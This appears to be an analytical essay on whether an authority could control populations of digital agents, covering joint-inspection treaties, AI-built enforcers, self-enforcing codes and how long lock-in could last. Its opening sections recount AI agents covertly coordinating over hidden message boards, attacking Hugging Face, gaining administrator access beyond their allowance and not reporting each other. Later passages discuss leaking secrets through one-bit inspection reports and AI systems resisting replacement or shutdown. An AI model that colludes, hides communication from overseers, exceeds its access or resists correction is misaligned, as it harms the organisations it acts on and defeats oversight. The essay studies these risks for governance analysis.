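The agents did not report each other unprompted, which is bad news for an authority that hopes conspirators will betray each other. If each of 1,200 agents had decided independently and had even a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance of no report would have been about six in a million. But near-copies don't decide independently, and these agents also had no obvious reporting channel, no reward for using it and no reason to suspect that an invitation was a trap. An authority could supply all three, and the incident suggests that it would have to.

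### How OpenAI found and stopped the activity

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this behaviour several times before they understood it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving each other notes since May, when one of them asked for a file it couldn't find. An internal team noticed message-board activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents using an improvised board during an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

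On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that the service they were using went down. OpenAI took it offline and switched to a fresh version, which erased all the messages. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the communication between agents mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had started new boards. OpenAI points out that the research model had been trained while the earlier boards existed. The agents may have learned to look for such boards, and OpenAI had erased their messages without returning them to a state from before that possible learning. An authority that used resets to break up a conspiracy could make the same mistake.

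The attack had mostly ended before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Activity fell sharply, although the attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced a security incident on 16 July.

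OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and on 20 July, twelve days after the first message on the main board, it found evidence connecting them to the attack. OpenAI stopped the test and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

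So the owner of the hardware did stop the agents once it understood what was happening. Agents that wanted to stay in control might have been harder to stop, since by 19 July some agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of OpenAI's research systems. The response was delayed mostly because people who had seen the activity did not recognise its importance. More monitoring would not have helped much without someone to interpret the results. OpenAI now plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning more closely.

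Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack, had trouble interpreting the records. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The team did not catch an analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if one had lied.

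## Could enforceable agreements take the place of a ruler?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work and accepted vetoes from one another without a ruler. Such coordination could endanger an authority, but it might also make one unnecessary, because digital agents might be able to prevent wars and arms races themselves if they could make agreements and enforce them on each other.

### Joint inspection teams

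Shulman worked out how two states that don't trust each other might enforce a treaty. Copies from one superorganism run the first state's government, and copies from another run the second's. Both states would be safer if neither developed a certain weapon. But each suspects the other would develop it in secret, and neither wants foreign inspectors to learn how it defends itself.

In Shulman's scheme, every inspection team includes a copy from each lineage. The team runs inside a protected program that both governments can read before they agree to use it. All members see the same sensor data, so neither side's inspector has to take the other's word for what a laboratory contains. The teams would observe and test every citizen for violations, which would take about as many resources as watching them for any other purpose.

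The inspectors may send only short, public messages. If every inspection ended with a report of either "compliant" or "violation", each report would carry one bit, and a thousand reports would carry about as much information as 20 words of English, which is still enough to leak a secret encryption key. But an inspector who used the reports as a code would have to file some false reports, and its partner, who had seen the same evidence, would notice.

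The inspectors also return to a saved state at regular intervals, so they can't take home what they learned about the other side's defences. Shulman expects this to let states admit each other's inspectors without fearing that the information would help an attacker, except in an attack to punish a breach of the treaty.

One honest inspector is enough to expose a violation, because each can raise the alarm alone. A state that cheats has to silence one foreign inspector in a two-state treaty, but four in a coalition of five. If it had an independent one-in-ten chance of subverting each inspector, its chance of silencing all four would be one in 10,000.

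Shulman suggests that this scheme could lead to a singleton, rather than replace one, as more and more superorganisms joined. If they did not unite, he fears, competition would push each of them to alter its own minds to make its workers more productive, even at a higher risk of insanity or changed values. He adds that they would have to unite before emulations spread too far into space.

### Unequal growth, hidden machines and disputed findings

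Inspections would not stop one side from becoming much stronger than the other. Suppose two economies of equal size sign a treaty, and then one doubles every four weeks and the other every five. A year later, the first is about six times as large as the second.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi explains why agreements that shift power can be fragile. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could avoid fighting by giving that country 60% of what is in dispute. But those resources would make it stronger still, and it could then demand more. The weaker country might therefore prefer to fight while it still had a chance of winning. This is a commitment problem, which arises when a party can't bind its future self to keep an agreement.

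Joint inspectors could warn the weaker side that its rival was pulling ahead, but the warning might make war more likely. A better treaty would require the faster-growing side to share its new hardware or limit its growth, and the inspectors could check that it complied. That side would agree only if it believed that avoiding war was worth more than the lead it gave up.

Inspectors can test only the agents they can find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit how much computation anyone could use to train an AI system. The coalition would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. According to the paper, the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could weaken it.

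Fast growth also makes slow detection more dangerous. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding a hidden data centre each week, they would take 20 weeks on average to find it. In that time, a population of agents there that doubled every four weeks would grow to 32 times its original size, though its growing need for chips and electricity would make it easier to find.

The two inspectors might also disagree. If one reported a violation and the other denied it, outsiders would have only two short, contradictory messages. The states could replay the inspection from the team's saved state and the recorded sensor data, with inspectors from neutral lineages watching. This would expose an inspector who had lied about the data, but not a faulty sensor or a program that one side had rigged.

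Rigged programs can fool expert readers. Assadi describes the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which challenged programmers to write rigged but harmless-looking software for checking whether an object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program secretly changed how many bytes it analysed, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A state could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows formal proofs about programs, but the two sides could still misunderstand what a proof had established.

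Even when nobody disputes a finding of cheating, someone still has to act on it. Assadi considers an idea that Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed for environmental treaties, in which each state deposits a large sum in advance and loses it if it breaks the rules. If a state would gain 30 by cheating and inspectors would catch it half the time, a deposit of more than 60 should deter it, assuming it is risk-neutral. But no deposit would deter a state that expected cheating to give it control over whoever held the deposit.

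### Building an enforcer together

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a more powerful remedy, in which states with conflicting aims jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise between them and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The states would not have to trust each other's future intentions, because the AI systems would uphold the compromise even if one state changed its mind.

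Assadi mentions a similar proposal by Bostrom and Shulman for "treaty bots", but points out that adversaries would have to trust each other not to sabotage the engineering. A side would gain far more from building a secret loyalty into the enforcer than from rigging a detector. Each side would want to inspect the enforcer's internal workings before arming it, but current transparency tools would only partly allow this.

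To restrain every member, the enforcer would have to be stronger than any one of them, and probably stronger than most of them combined. If the members couldn't switch it off, they would have created a ruler, at least for the matters their treaty covered. If the strongest member could switch it off alone, the treaty would last only as long as that member wanted it to.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a section called "Unification by treaty", about a world in which several powers remain after machine superintelligence arrives. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's online summary of the chapter, these powers would benefit from collaborating because they could avoid wars and arms races and could colonise space. Bostrom claims much the same benefits for a singleton in his earlier note. The section is part of a discussion of how a singleton might form after superintelligence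 arrives, so he too treats a strong treaty as a route to a singleton.

### A code that enforces itself

An order might not need a separate enforcer if its members had enough reason to enforce it themselves. Bostrom describes a moral code whose followers favour each other. It could spread in this way if enough agents accepted it at the start and could monitor compliance.

A small repeated game, with invented numbers, shows when joining pays. Agents meet in random pairs, over and over. Two followers cooperate and get 3 each. If either agent is an outsider, they don't trust each other and get 1 each. Followers also pay 0.5 per meeting towards monitoring. If *x* is the share of agents who follow the code, a follower gets on average

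3x + (1 − x) − 0.5 = 0.5 + 2x

An outsider always gets 1, so an agent does better by joining only when more than 25% of agents already follow the code. Above that level, each new follower makes joining more attractive to the rest.

The code also has to deter its followers from cheating each other. Suppose a follower can get a payoff of 5 instead of 3 by betraying another follower, and the others expel it if they find out. If there is a 90% chance after each meeting that the game will continue, the follower can expect nine more meetings. It will stay honest only if its expected loss from expulsion is greater than the 2 it would gain.

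| Share who follow the code | What membership adds per meeting | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 | 15% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 44% |
| 30% | 0.1 | Even 100% is not enough |

With these numbers, the code can't sustain itself until about 36% of agents follow it, no matter how good the monitoring is. Strangers might never reach that point, because the first to join would be worse off for it. But a single large lineage could reach that share by copying itself, if its members already trusted each other.

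Digital agents could evade expulsion more easily than people can. An expelled agent might return as a new copy under another name, and a copy that expects to run for only an hour would lose few future interactions by being expelled. The followers would therefore have to attach reputations to lineages of copies and have a reliable way to identify each agent's lineage.

Bostrom would call such an order a singleton only if the code were prescriptive enough to make the whole society act in a coordinated way towards some goal. A rule against theft would not do this, even if everybody obeyed it. The code also does not have to be good. Agents in the game would have the same reason to adopt a cruel code if its followers shunned everyone else.

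### Property, contract and trade

Hanson doubts that emulations would need anything so ambitious. In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply provide most of the gains that Shulman expects from superorganisms. For example, Shulman relies on shared values to make emulations accept deletion when their work is done, whereas Hanson would have them settle the terms before copying. An emulation would agree that its copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to run. Hanson compares such copies to farmers, who long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough food.

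A copy might regret the deal when its money ran out. Hanson accepts that there would be some selection for humans and emulations who kept to such terms peacefully, but probably much less than loyal devotion to a superorganism would require. He also points out that superorganisms would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving their members. Once a legal system existed for that purpose, applying the same rules between copies in one lineage would cost little more.

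Hanson's argument is strong when applied to work but weak when applied to weapons. A court can settle a dispute between two employers because the police will enforce its judgment, but two armed powers have no court above them. Property rights also can't prevent a race for resources that nobody owns yet, and Hanson's own model of space colonisation predicts such a race without a singleton. Several governments could protect property in their own territories, as they do now, but they would still have to keep the peace with each other.

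### Rights in place of mutual threats

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade might discourage war between humans and future AI systems with their own goals, even where no court could punish an attack. Under present law, AI systems are property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would do better to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI would have reason to resist. They model this conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other.

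They argue that imposing legal duties on the AI systems would not solve the problem, because systems that already expect humans to shut them down have little more to fear from a penalty. A right not to be shut down arbitrarily would also fail on its own. Humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it as the systems became more capable, and any gain to one side would be roughly a loss to the other.

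Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI system might then trade a cancer cure to humans for computing power. A contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But the two sides could make billions of small bargains that benefited both, and they would lose those benefits if they went to war.

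Some illustrative payoffs show the effect. If both sides keep the peace, each gets 50, and if both attack, each gets 20. If only one attacks, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does. The result changes if the two sides also have trade worth 10 a year to each. Trade ends if either side attacks, and even in peace it has only a 90% chance of continuing from one year to the next. It is worth 100 to each side on average, so mutual peace is worth 150 to each, well above the 80 from a successful attack.

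In this example, trade makes peace the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is more than about 22% likely to keep the peace. Before trade, attacking was better even for a side that was certain its rival would keep the peace. Trade still doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack should attack.

Enforceable agreements work only between parties that need each other. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, roughly at human level. Humans can control weaker systems without bargaining, while much stronger ones might have nothing to gain or fear from humans. Human labour could still remain worth buying for a surprisingly long time. Even if AI systems were better at every valuable task, they might leave some work to humans so they could concentrate on the tasks where their advantage was greatest.

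An authority that could copy, reset and replace its subjects would have much less reason to trade with them. If an attacker in the example could force the loser to go on working and so keep the whole 100, a successful attack would be worth 180, and peace would no longer be the better choice. Private-law rights therefore look more useful for preventing an authority from gaining total control than for restraining one that already has it.

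### When does coordination amount to a singleton?

Assadi's paper is about how to avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. In principle, a world government could prevent such an outcome, and so could strong coordination among many powers or a defensive advantage so great that each society could ignore its rivals.

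If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. That is the chance of having no world government, times the chance of having no strong coordination in that case, times the chance of having no strong defensive advantage if both of those are missing. If each of these chances were 60%, the minimum would be about 22%. Assadi does not defend any particular figure, but argues that ruling out an evolutionary future requires high confidence in at least one of the three conditions.

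Coordination without a ruler has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered locations and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved one location a day, and the fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. But a fisher who cheated could take only some of his neighbours' catch, whereas a state that broke a weapons treaty might be able to conquer the other members.

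A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. Before the early modern period, hunter-gatherers on some remote islands could keep their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The distances between galaxies might one day protect space settlements in the same way.

Assadi admits that the line between strong coordination and world government may be fuzzy, citing the United States under the Articles of Confederation (1781 to 1789), which might have been one state or many. Singletons raise the same difficulty, because the EA Forum's definition requires only that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent". Bostrom likewise says that a singleton need not be monolithic. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the old picture of AI as a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong. Even if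 they are right, many separate minds could still make up a singleton.

Bostrom's definition requires an authority to be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. These two powers are a more useful test than the number of minds involved.

| Arrangement | Can it stop any member from overthrowing it? | Can it settle major issues for everyone? | Is it a singleton? |
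|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between armed powers | No | No | No |
| Separate societies with strong defences | No common order to overthrow | No | No |
| Inspection treaty that members can leave | Only by going to war | Only those in the treaty | No |
| Self-enforcing code that everyone follows | Yes, if expulsion is ruinous | Only if the code is detailed enough | Possibly |
| Joint enforcer stronger than all its members | Yes | Yes, if the members give it that power | Yes, if it has both powers |

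By this test, coordination avoids a singleton when members remain free to leave or are secure enough not to need each other. But an agreement that could reliably prevent every war and arms race would need enforcement that no member could resist. Coordination that strong would still be a singleton, in a different form. The form matters a great deal to the members, because they could negotiate limits on a joint enforcer before giving it power over them, which a conqueror's subjects could not do.

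The members would have their best chance to set those limits while they were still strong enough to refuse. The treaty would also be most vulnerable then, because a member could seize the half-built enforcer and use it to rule the rest.

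## How long and how far could control last?

An authority that runs even a small risk of collapse every year will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of lasting *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for a century and 0.004% for a thousand years. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an authority would need to cut its yearly risk to about 0.00007%, or one in 1.4 million.

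An authority is much more likely to last if its risk of collapse keeps falling. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the authority has about a 10% chance of collapsing in the first century and about 5% in the second. Its chance of never collapsing is about 82%. A few invented cases show how much the odds depend on how the risk falls.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Odds of lasting 1,000 years | Odds of lasting a million years | Odds of lasting a trillion years |
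|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 0.004% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.1%, constant | 37% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.1%, halving every century until it reaches one in a million | 82% | 30% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% in the first century, half that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on | 75% | 38% | 9% |

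In the fourth case, the authority gets rid of almost every danger but can't reduce the yearly risk from the last one below one in a million. That risk makes the authority's eventual fall nearly certain.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the risk could fall if an institution built up its stability in stages. The institution wouldn't have to decide at the start what to make permanent, and many of the costs would be fixed. For example, once a government had a system for vetting all its important AI, running that system for longer or more strictly might cost little extra.

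Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a process it calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which the leaders of a world government secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and use those 20 to secure it for another 40. If each stage were twice as long as the last, they would need 17 stages to pass a million years. MacAskill gives no figures for the chance of success at each stage, but if it were 90%, the leaders would have about a 17% chance of completing all 17, and if it were 99%, they would have about an 84% chance. To have a good chance of lasting forever, they would need each stage to be less likely to fail than the one before, even though it is longer.

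He also thinks the process may have already begun. The founders of the United States wrote some of their values into a constitution that has lasted for more than two centuries. If their country built the first superintelligence and used it to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long run. But many other constitutions have failed, so the survival of this one is weak evidence about the odds of success.

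### Keeping a goal intact

The record of what the authority wants is the easiest thing to make permanent. Suppose a computer stores each bit of that record in three places, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping before the next check. At each check, the computer takes the majority value and rewrites any copy that disagrees. It gets the bit wrong only if at least two copies have flipped since the last check, which happens about three times in a million checks. With nine copies, it happens about once in eight trillion checks.

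Better codes can protect a message from errors with much less extra data than plain copying. According to the noisy channel theorem, a result in information theory, an engineer can make the chance of error in a long message as small as she likes while lengthening the message by only a constant factor. Protecting a calculation is harder, because a mistake in one step spoils the next. The simplest remedy is to run each part on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as many machines as a calculation of a million steps.

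All of this assumes that errors occur independently, so the authority would also keep its copies far apart to prevent a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all. Suppose it had ten sites, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaced every lost site before the next year. If the disasters were independent, the chance of losing all ten in a given year would be one in 10²⁰. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy the record.

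*AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If an authority faced the same risk every century, it would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years and practically no chance of surviving them for a billion. But Ord's estimate is for humans. Biological pandemics don't infect software, and asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants. Digital agents with nuclear power, or a few years of stored energy, could keep running in the dark.

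Computer viruses would be less likely than biological ones to evolve into a plague. Biological viruses evolve because small copying errors produce new variants, and error correction would remove almost all such errors from digital copies. The authority would still need to watch for viruses that somebody had written on purpose.

### Applying an old goal in a new world

A perfectly preserved goal can still be hard to apply. Writing has preserved the words of the Bible, but nobody can ask the people who wrote them about the moral problems that later technology created. An authority could ask a stored copy of the original mind, but the answers would depend on what the copy had learned since waking. Suppose an authority exists to prevent slavery, and somebody designs a worker who wants only to serve. To judge whether this is slavery, a mind stored a million years earlier would have to learn how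 such workers are made and how they live, and learning this might change its own idea of slavery.

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik compares a civilisation's values to a golf ball rolling about at random. If the ball drops into a hole, it will probably stay there until an outside force knocks it out. Agents with goals have a strong reason to seek values that are stable in this way. For example, if an arsonist rewrote a book lover's goals, the book lover would start burning books, which it would have strongly opposed beforehand.

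Tomasik suspects that a state in which goals stop changing is hard to reach. Advanced AI may be a kind of society, with many parts that interact in complicated ways and no single place where its goals are stored. Its overall goals would then shift whenever the mix of parts shifted. Digital goals are also much easier to edit than human ones, so advanced AI might speed up goal drift unless somebody worked hard to prevent it.

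Self-improvement creates a problem much like the one at the start of this section. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI system that changes itself a billion times without proving each change correct is almost certain to go wrong. If each change had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the system's goals, the goals would have a 37% chance of surviving all the changes. With a one-in-100-million risk per change, that chance would fall to about 0.005%. Proofs could stop these risks from adding up, but Tomasik thinks they would be extremely hard to produce for systems that learn as today's do. He also suspects that systems that are easier to prove things about can learn less freely.

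An authority could avoid the problem by changing very little. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could do so even while stagnating completely. A ruler that wanted only to stay in power might accept stagnation, but one that wanted to improve its subjects' lives would be giving up some of its aims to protect the others.

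Even well-protected values might not keep their influence. In a 2018 post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson accepts that designers might build AI systems whose values sit in small, separate modules with backup copies, and that such systems might drift much less than humans do. But he expects the values that shape the world to keep changing, because competition would give some systems more influence than others. This objection is weaker against a singleton than against a world of many powers, because a singleton could decide who was allowed to compete. Its officials could still compete for influence, though, and a change in who held the important posts could alter its policy even if nobody's values changed.

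### Would an authority without rivals decay?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal, and software rots even though it doesn't age. Hanson concludes that MacAskill must be assuming that some power keeps its values stable and also takes over the world. The only way he finds in the book for this to happen is Bostrom's scenario, in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. Hanson has long been sceptical of that scenario.

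In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) similarly object that *AGI and Lock-in* makes a strong assumption by positing a single dominant institution, and that it overlooks how institutions interact. The objection is fair if *AGI and Lock-in* is read as a forecast, but the paper claims only that such control is feasible.

Decay would threaten even an institution that had won such dominance. In a post on Overcoming Bias about whether world government would rot, Hanson cites research in which older firms were no more likely than young ones to die in a given year. If an authority aged in the same way, its yearly risk would stay constant, and the first two rows of the table show the results. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. If an authority also became more vulnerable, with its yearly risk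 starting at 0.1% and rising by 0.1 percentage points every century, it would have about a 0.4% chance of lasting a thousand years, compared with 37% if the risk stayed constant. Premodern states had rivals and mortal rulers, though, so their record is weak evidence about a digital world government.

Rulers can sometimes reverse the decay. The emperor Justinian had Roman law reorganised and simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and divided into separate parts, but he doesn't answer. An authority could plan a thorough reorganisation every few centuries, but it would then have to trust somebody to redesign the system that kept it in power.

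An authority with no rivals might not notice that it needed reorganising. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a dialogue on the forum GreaterWrong, one speaker argues that organisations without competitors get worse until they are only just competent enough to avoid destroying themselves, and can then survive one crisis at a time but not two at once. If two unrelated kinds of crisis each occurred in 1% of years, they would coincide about once in 10,000 years. A dynasty that lasted three centuries would have a 3% chance of facing both at once, while an authority that hoped to last a million years would face this about a hundred times.

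MacAskill starts from the same fact but argues, in an essay for Forethought, that a world government might last longer because it would lose one historically important source of pressure to change. Both effects could be real. A ruler without rivals needs less competence to survive, but will probably also have less. It is in danger if its competence falls below what it needs to control its own subjects, who may still be competing with each other and improving.

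MacAskill suggests that rulers could avoid this danger by designing their subjects. If most of a dictatorship's population were AI, its rulers could choose what the citizens wanted, and would not need to watch citizens they knew would never rebel. But citizens designed to approve of everything would also not complain when the government made a mistake, so the rulers would lose their last source of unwelcome news.

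Elections are one way to correct bad policy without foreign rivals. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. They expect this kind of correction to matter more in the far future, because the range of possible paths will be wider and an undying ruler could keep a bad policy in place much longer. An authority whose supreme power lay in a constitution could allow elections without giving up that power, but the voters would need enough independence to be able to dislike the government.

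Better government might bring a different kind of decline. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that existing forms of government seem to become less competent at larger scales, and that a world government of any of these kinds probably wouldn't last long. He is more worried about futarchy, his own proposal to let betting markets choose the policies most likely to meet measurable goals. A world futarchy might be competent enough to survive. If its goal was to last as long as possible and keep its residents happy, it might block every rival while its civilisation shrank "comfortably toward extinction".

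Competition normally limits this sort of decline. Hanson argues in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that strong government lets a society function with less competition, so a society with harmful goals can go wrong faster and one with good goals can recover faster. He expects this variation among societies to be useful in the long run because successful societies can replace failed ones, but under a singleton there might be no other society to do so.

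### From millions of years to trillions

No authority could last forever on Earth. Complex life here will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, and the Sun will probably consume the planet in seven to eight billion. Software might outlast the plants and animals, but it would still have to leave before the planet was destroyed, so even an authority that wanted to halt progress would first need to develop space travel.

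Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about these longer periods. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they say that, leaving aliens aside, a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. These are probabilities that such a society is possible, so the chance that anyone will build one must be lower. The paper also acknowledges that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years. A trillion years is more than 70 times the universe's present age, which leaves plenty of time for physical events that nobody has predicted.

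Authorities could rule for most of the future even if none of them lasted forever, because a free society keeps getting new chances to become locked in, as Karnofsky observed. Suppose a free world has a 1% chance per century of falling under a single authority, and each authority has a 0.1% chance per century of collapsing. The world would then spend about 91% of its time under some authority, although each would last only 100,000 years on average. That would not lock in any particular set of values, because each new authority could have different ones, but this might make little difference to the people living under them.

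### Distance and speed

No signal can travel faster than light, so a signal that follows the Earth's surface to the far side and back takes at least 0.13 seconds. A human would hardly notice that delay, but to an agent running a thousand times faster, it would feel like more than two minutes.

| Distance from the authority | Shortest wait for a reply | How long it feels at 1,000 times human speed |
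|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes 13 seconds |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | 4 to 31 days |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |

Delays on this scale wouldn't prevent one authority from ruling the Earth. To agents running at a million times human speed, a reply from the far side of the planet would seem to take about a day and a half, and human empires have governed provinces by letters that took months. By that standard, an authority on Earth could also send laws and budgets to fast agents on Mars.

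An authority on Earth could not respond to emergencies on Mars in time. In the earlier example of a riot spreading through a hundred fast agents, everyone had joined within six seconds. News of a riot on Mars would take at least three minutes to reach Earth, and an order to pause the servers would take at least another three to get back. Enforcers on Mars would therefore need the power to shut down the planet's computers without permission from Earth, and they could use that same power to seize the planet. The authority could reduce the problem by making everyone on Mars run at human speed, but it would lose most of their work and give a large advantage to any group that secretly ran faster.

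Central control becomes almost impossible between stars. An enforcer near Proxima Centauri that referred a difficult question to judges on Earth would wait eight and a half years for a ruling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a civilisation that only wanted to survive the end of the Earth could settle a few neighbouring systems and put up with delays of a few years. To spread further, it would need colonies that could govern themselves.

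### Colonies that nobody supervises

Shulman warned in 2010 that emulations would have to unite before they spread too far into space. Otherwise, the groups that spent nearly all their resources on faster colonisation would claim most of the territory.

*AGI and Lock-in*, which he co-wrote, offers a more optimistic view of control over long distances. It argues that if every expedition leaves with the same stable goals, each colony can keep those goals without hearing from the others. Colonies might develop different methods over millions of years, but they could all carry a perfect copy of a procedure, chosen before departure, for settling their differences if they met.

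These two views are compatible. Independent groups that had already scattered would find it very hard to unite, but an authority that already ruled everyone could send out copies of itself. The colonies might still count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition if they shared the same basic values, even though none could give orders to another.

The colonies' values would have to be extremely stable, because each additional colony is another chance for failure. If there were a million colonies and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ever abandoning the original goals, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so. If one did, its nearest neighbours might not find out for years.

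What happened next would depend on whether attack or defence was easier. If defence was easier, as Karnofsky thinks it might be, the loyal colonies and the rebels would be safe from each other. The original values would survive almost everywhere, but the singleton would be over because nobody could suppress the rebels. If attack was easier, the loyal colonies could try to crush the rebels, but a rebel colony that struck first might take several systems before the rest could respond.

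Strong defences also don't protect space that nobody has claimed. Rebels willing to put all their resources into faster ships could get there first, which is the race Shulman feared. Karnofsky thinks this kind of competition could make the long run predictable even with nobody in control, since the most productive and aggressive beings would fill most of the galaxy. He contrasts this with a future in which governments lock in whatever they like, and with one that stays open, perhaps because somebody has deliberately kept it so.

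An authority could end the race by claiming everything within reach itself. According to MacAskill's essay for Forethought, minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each could carry an AI system and tiny robots to build an industrial base there. Collecting that much energy would be an enormous project, since the Sun gives off as much in one minute as reaches the Earth in about 4,000 years. But a group trying to escape would need only one spacecraft and one star, so the authority would have to stop every unauthorised launch until its own ships had taken all the territory within reach.

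Goldstein and Salib imagine an arrangement that would require much less of distant colonies. Planets would govern themselves within a hierarchy of federations, and the rules would get weaker as the federations got larger. The largest federation might set little more than ground rules for peaceful relations. This would suit the distances better than central control, but it would be a singleton only if somebody could enforce those ground rules on a planet that broke them.

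Aliens could challenge the authority even if every colony stayed loyal. Hanson expects a civilisation from Earth to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and he concludes that lasting forever is not a real possibility. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise lasting order. Meeting an equal power would end the authority's supremacy, but the authority might keep the star systems it already had if they were easy enough to defend.
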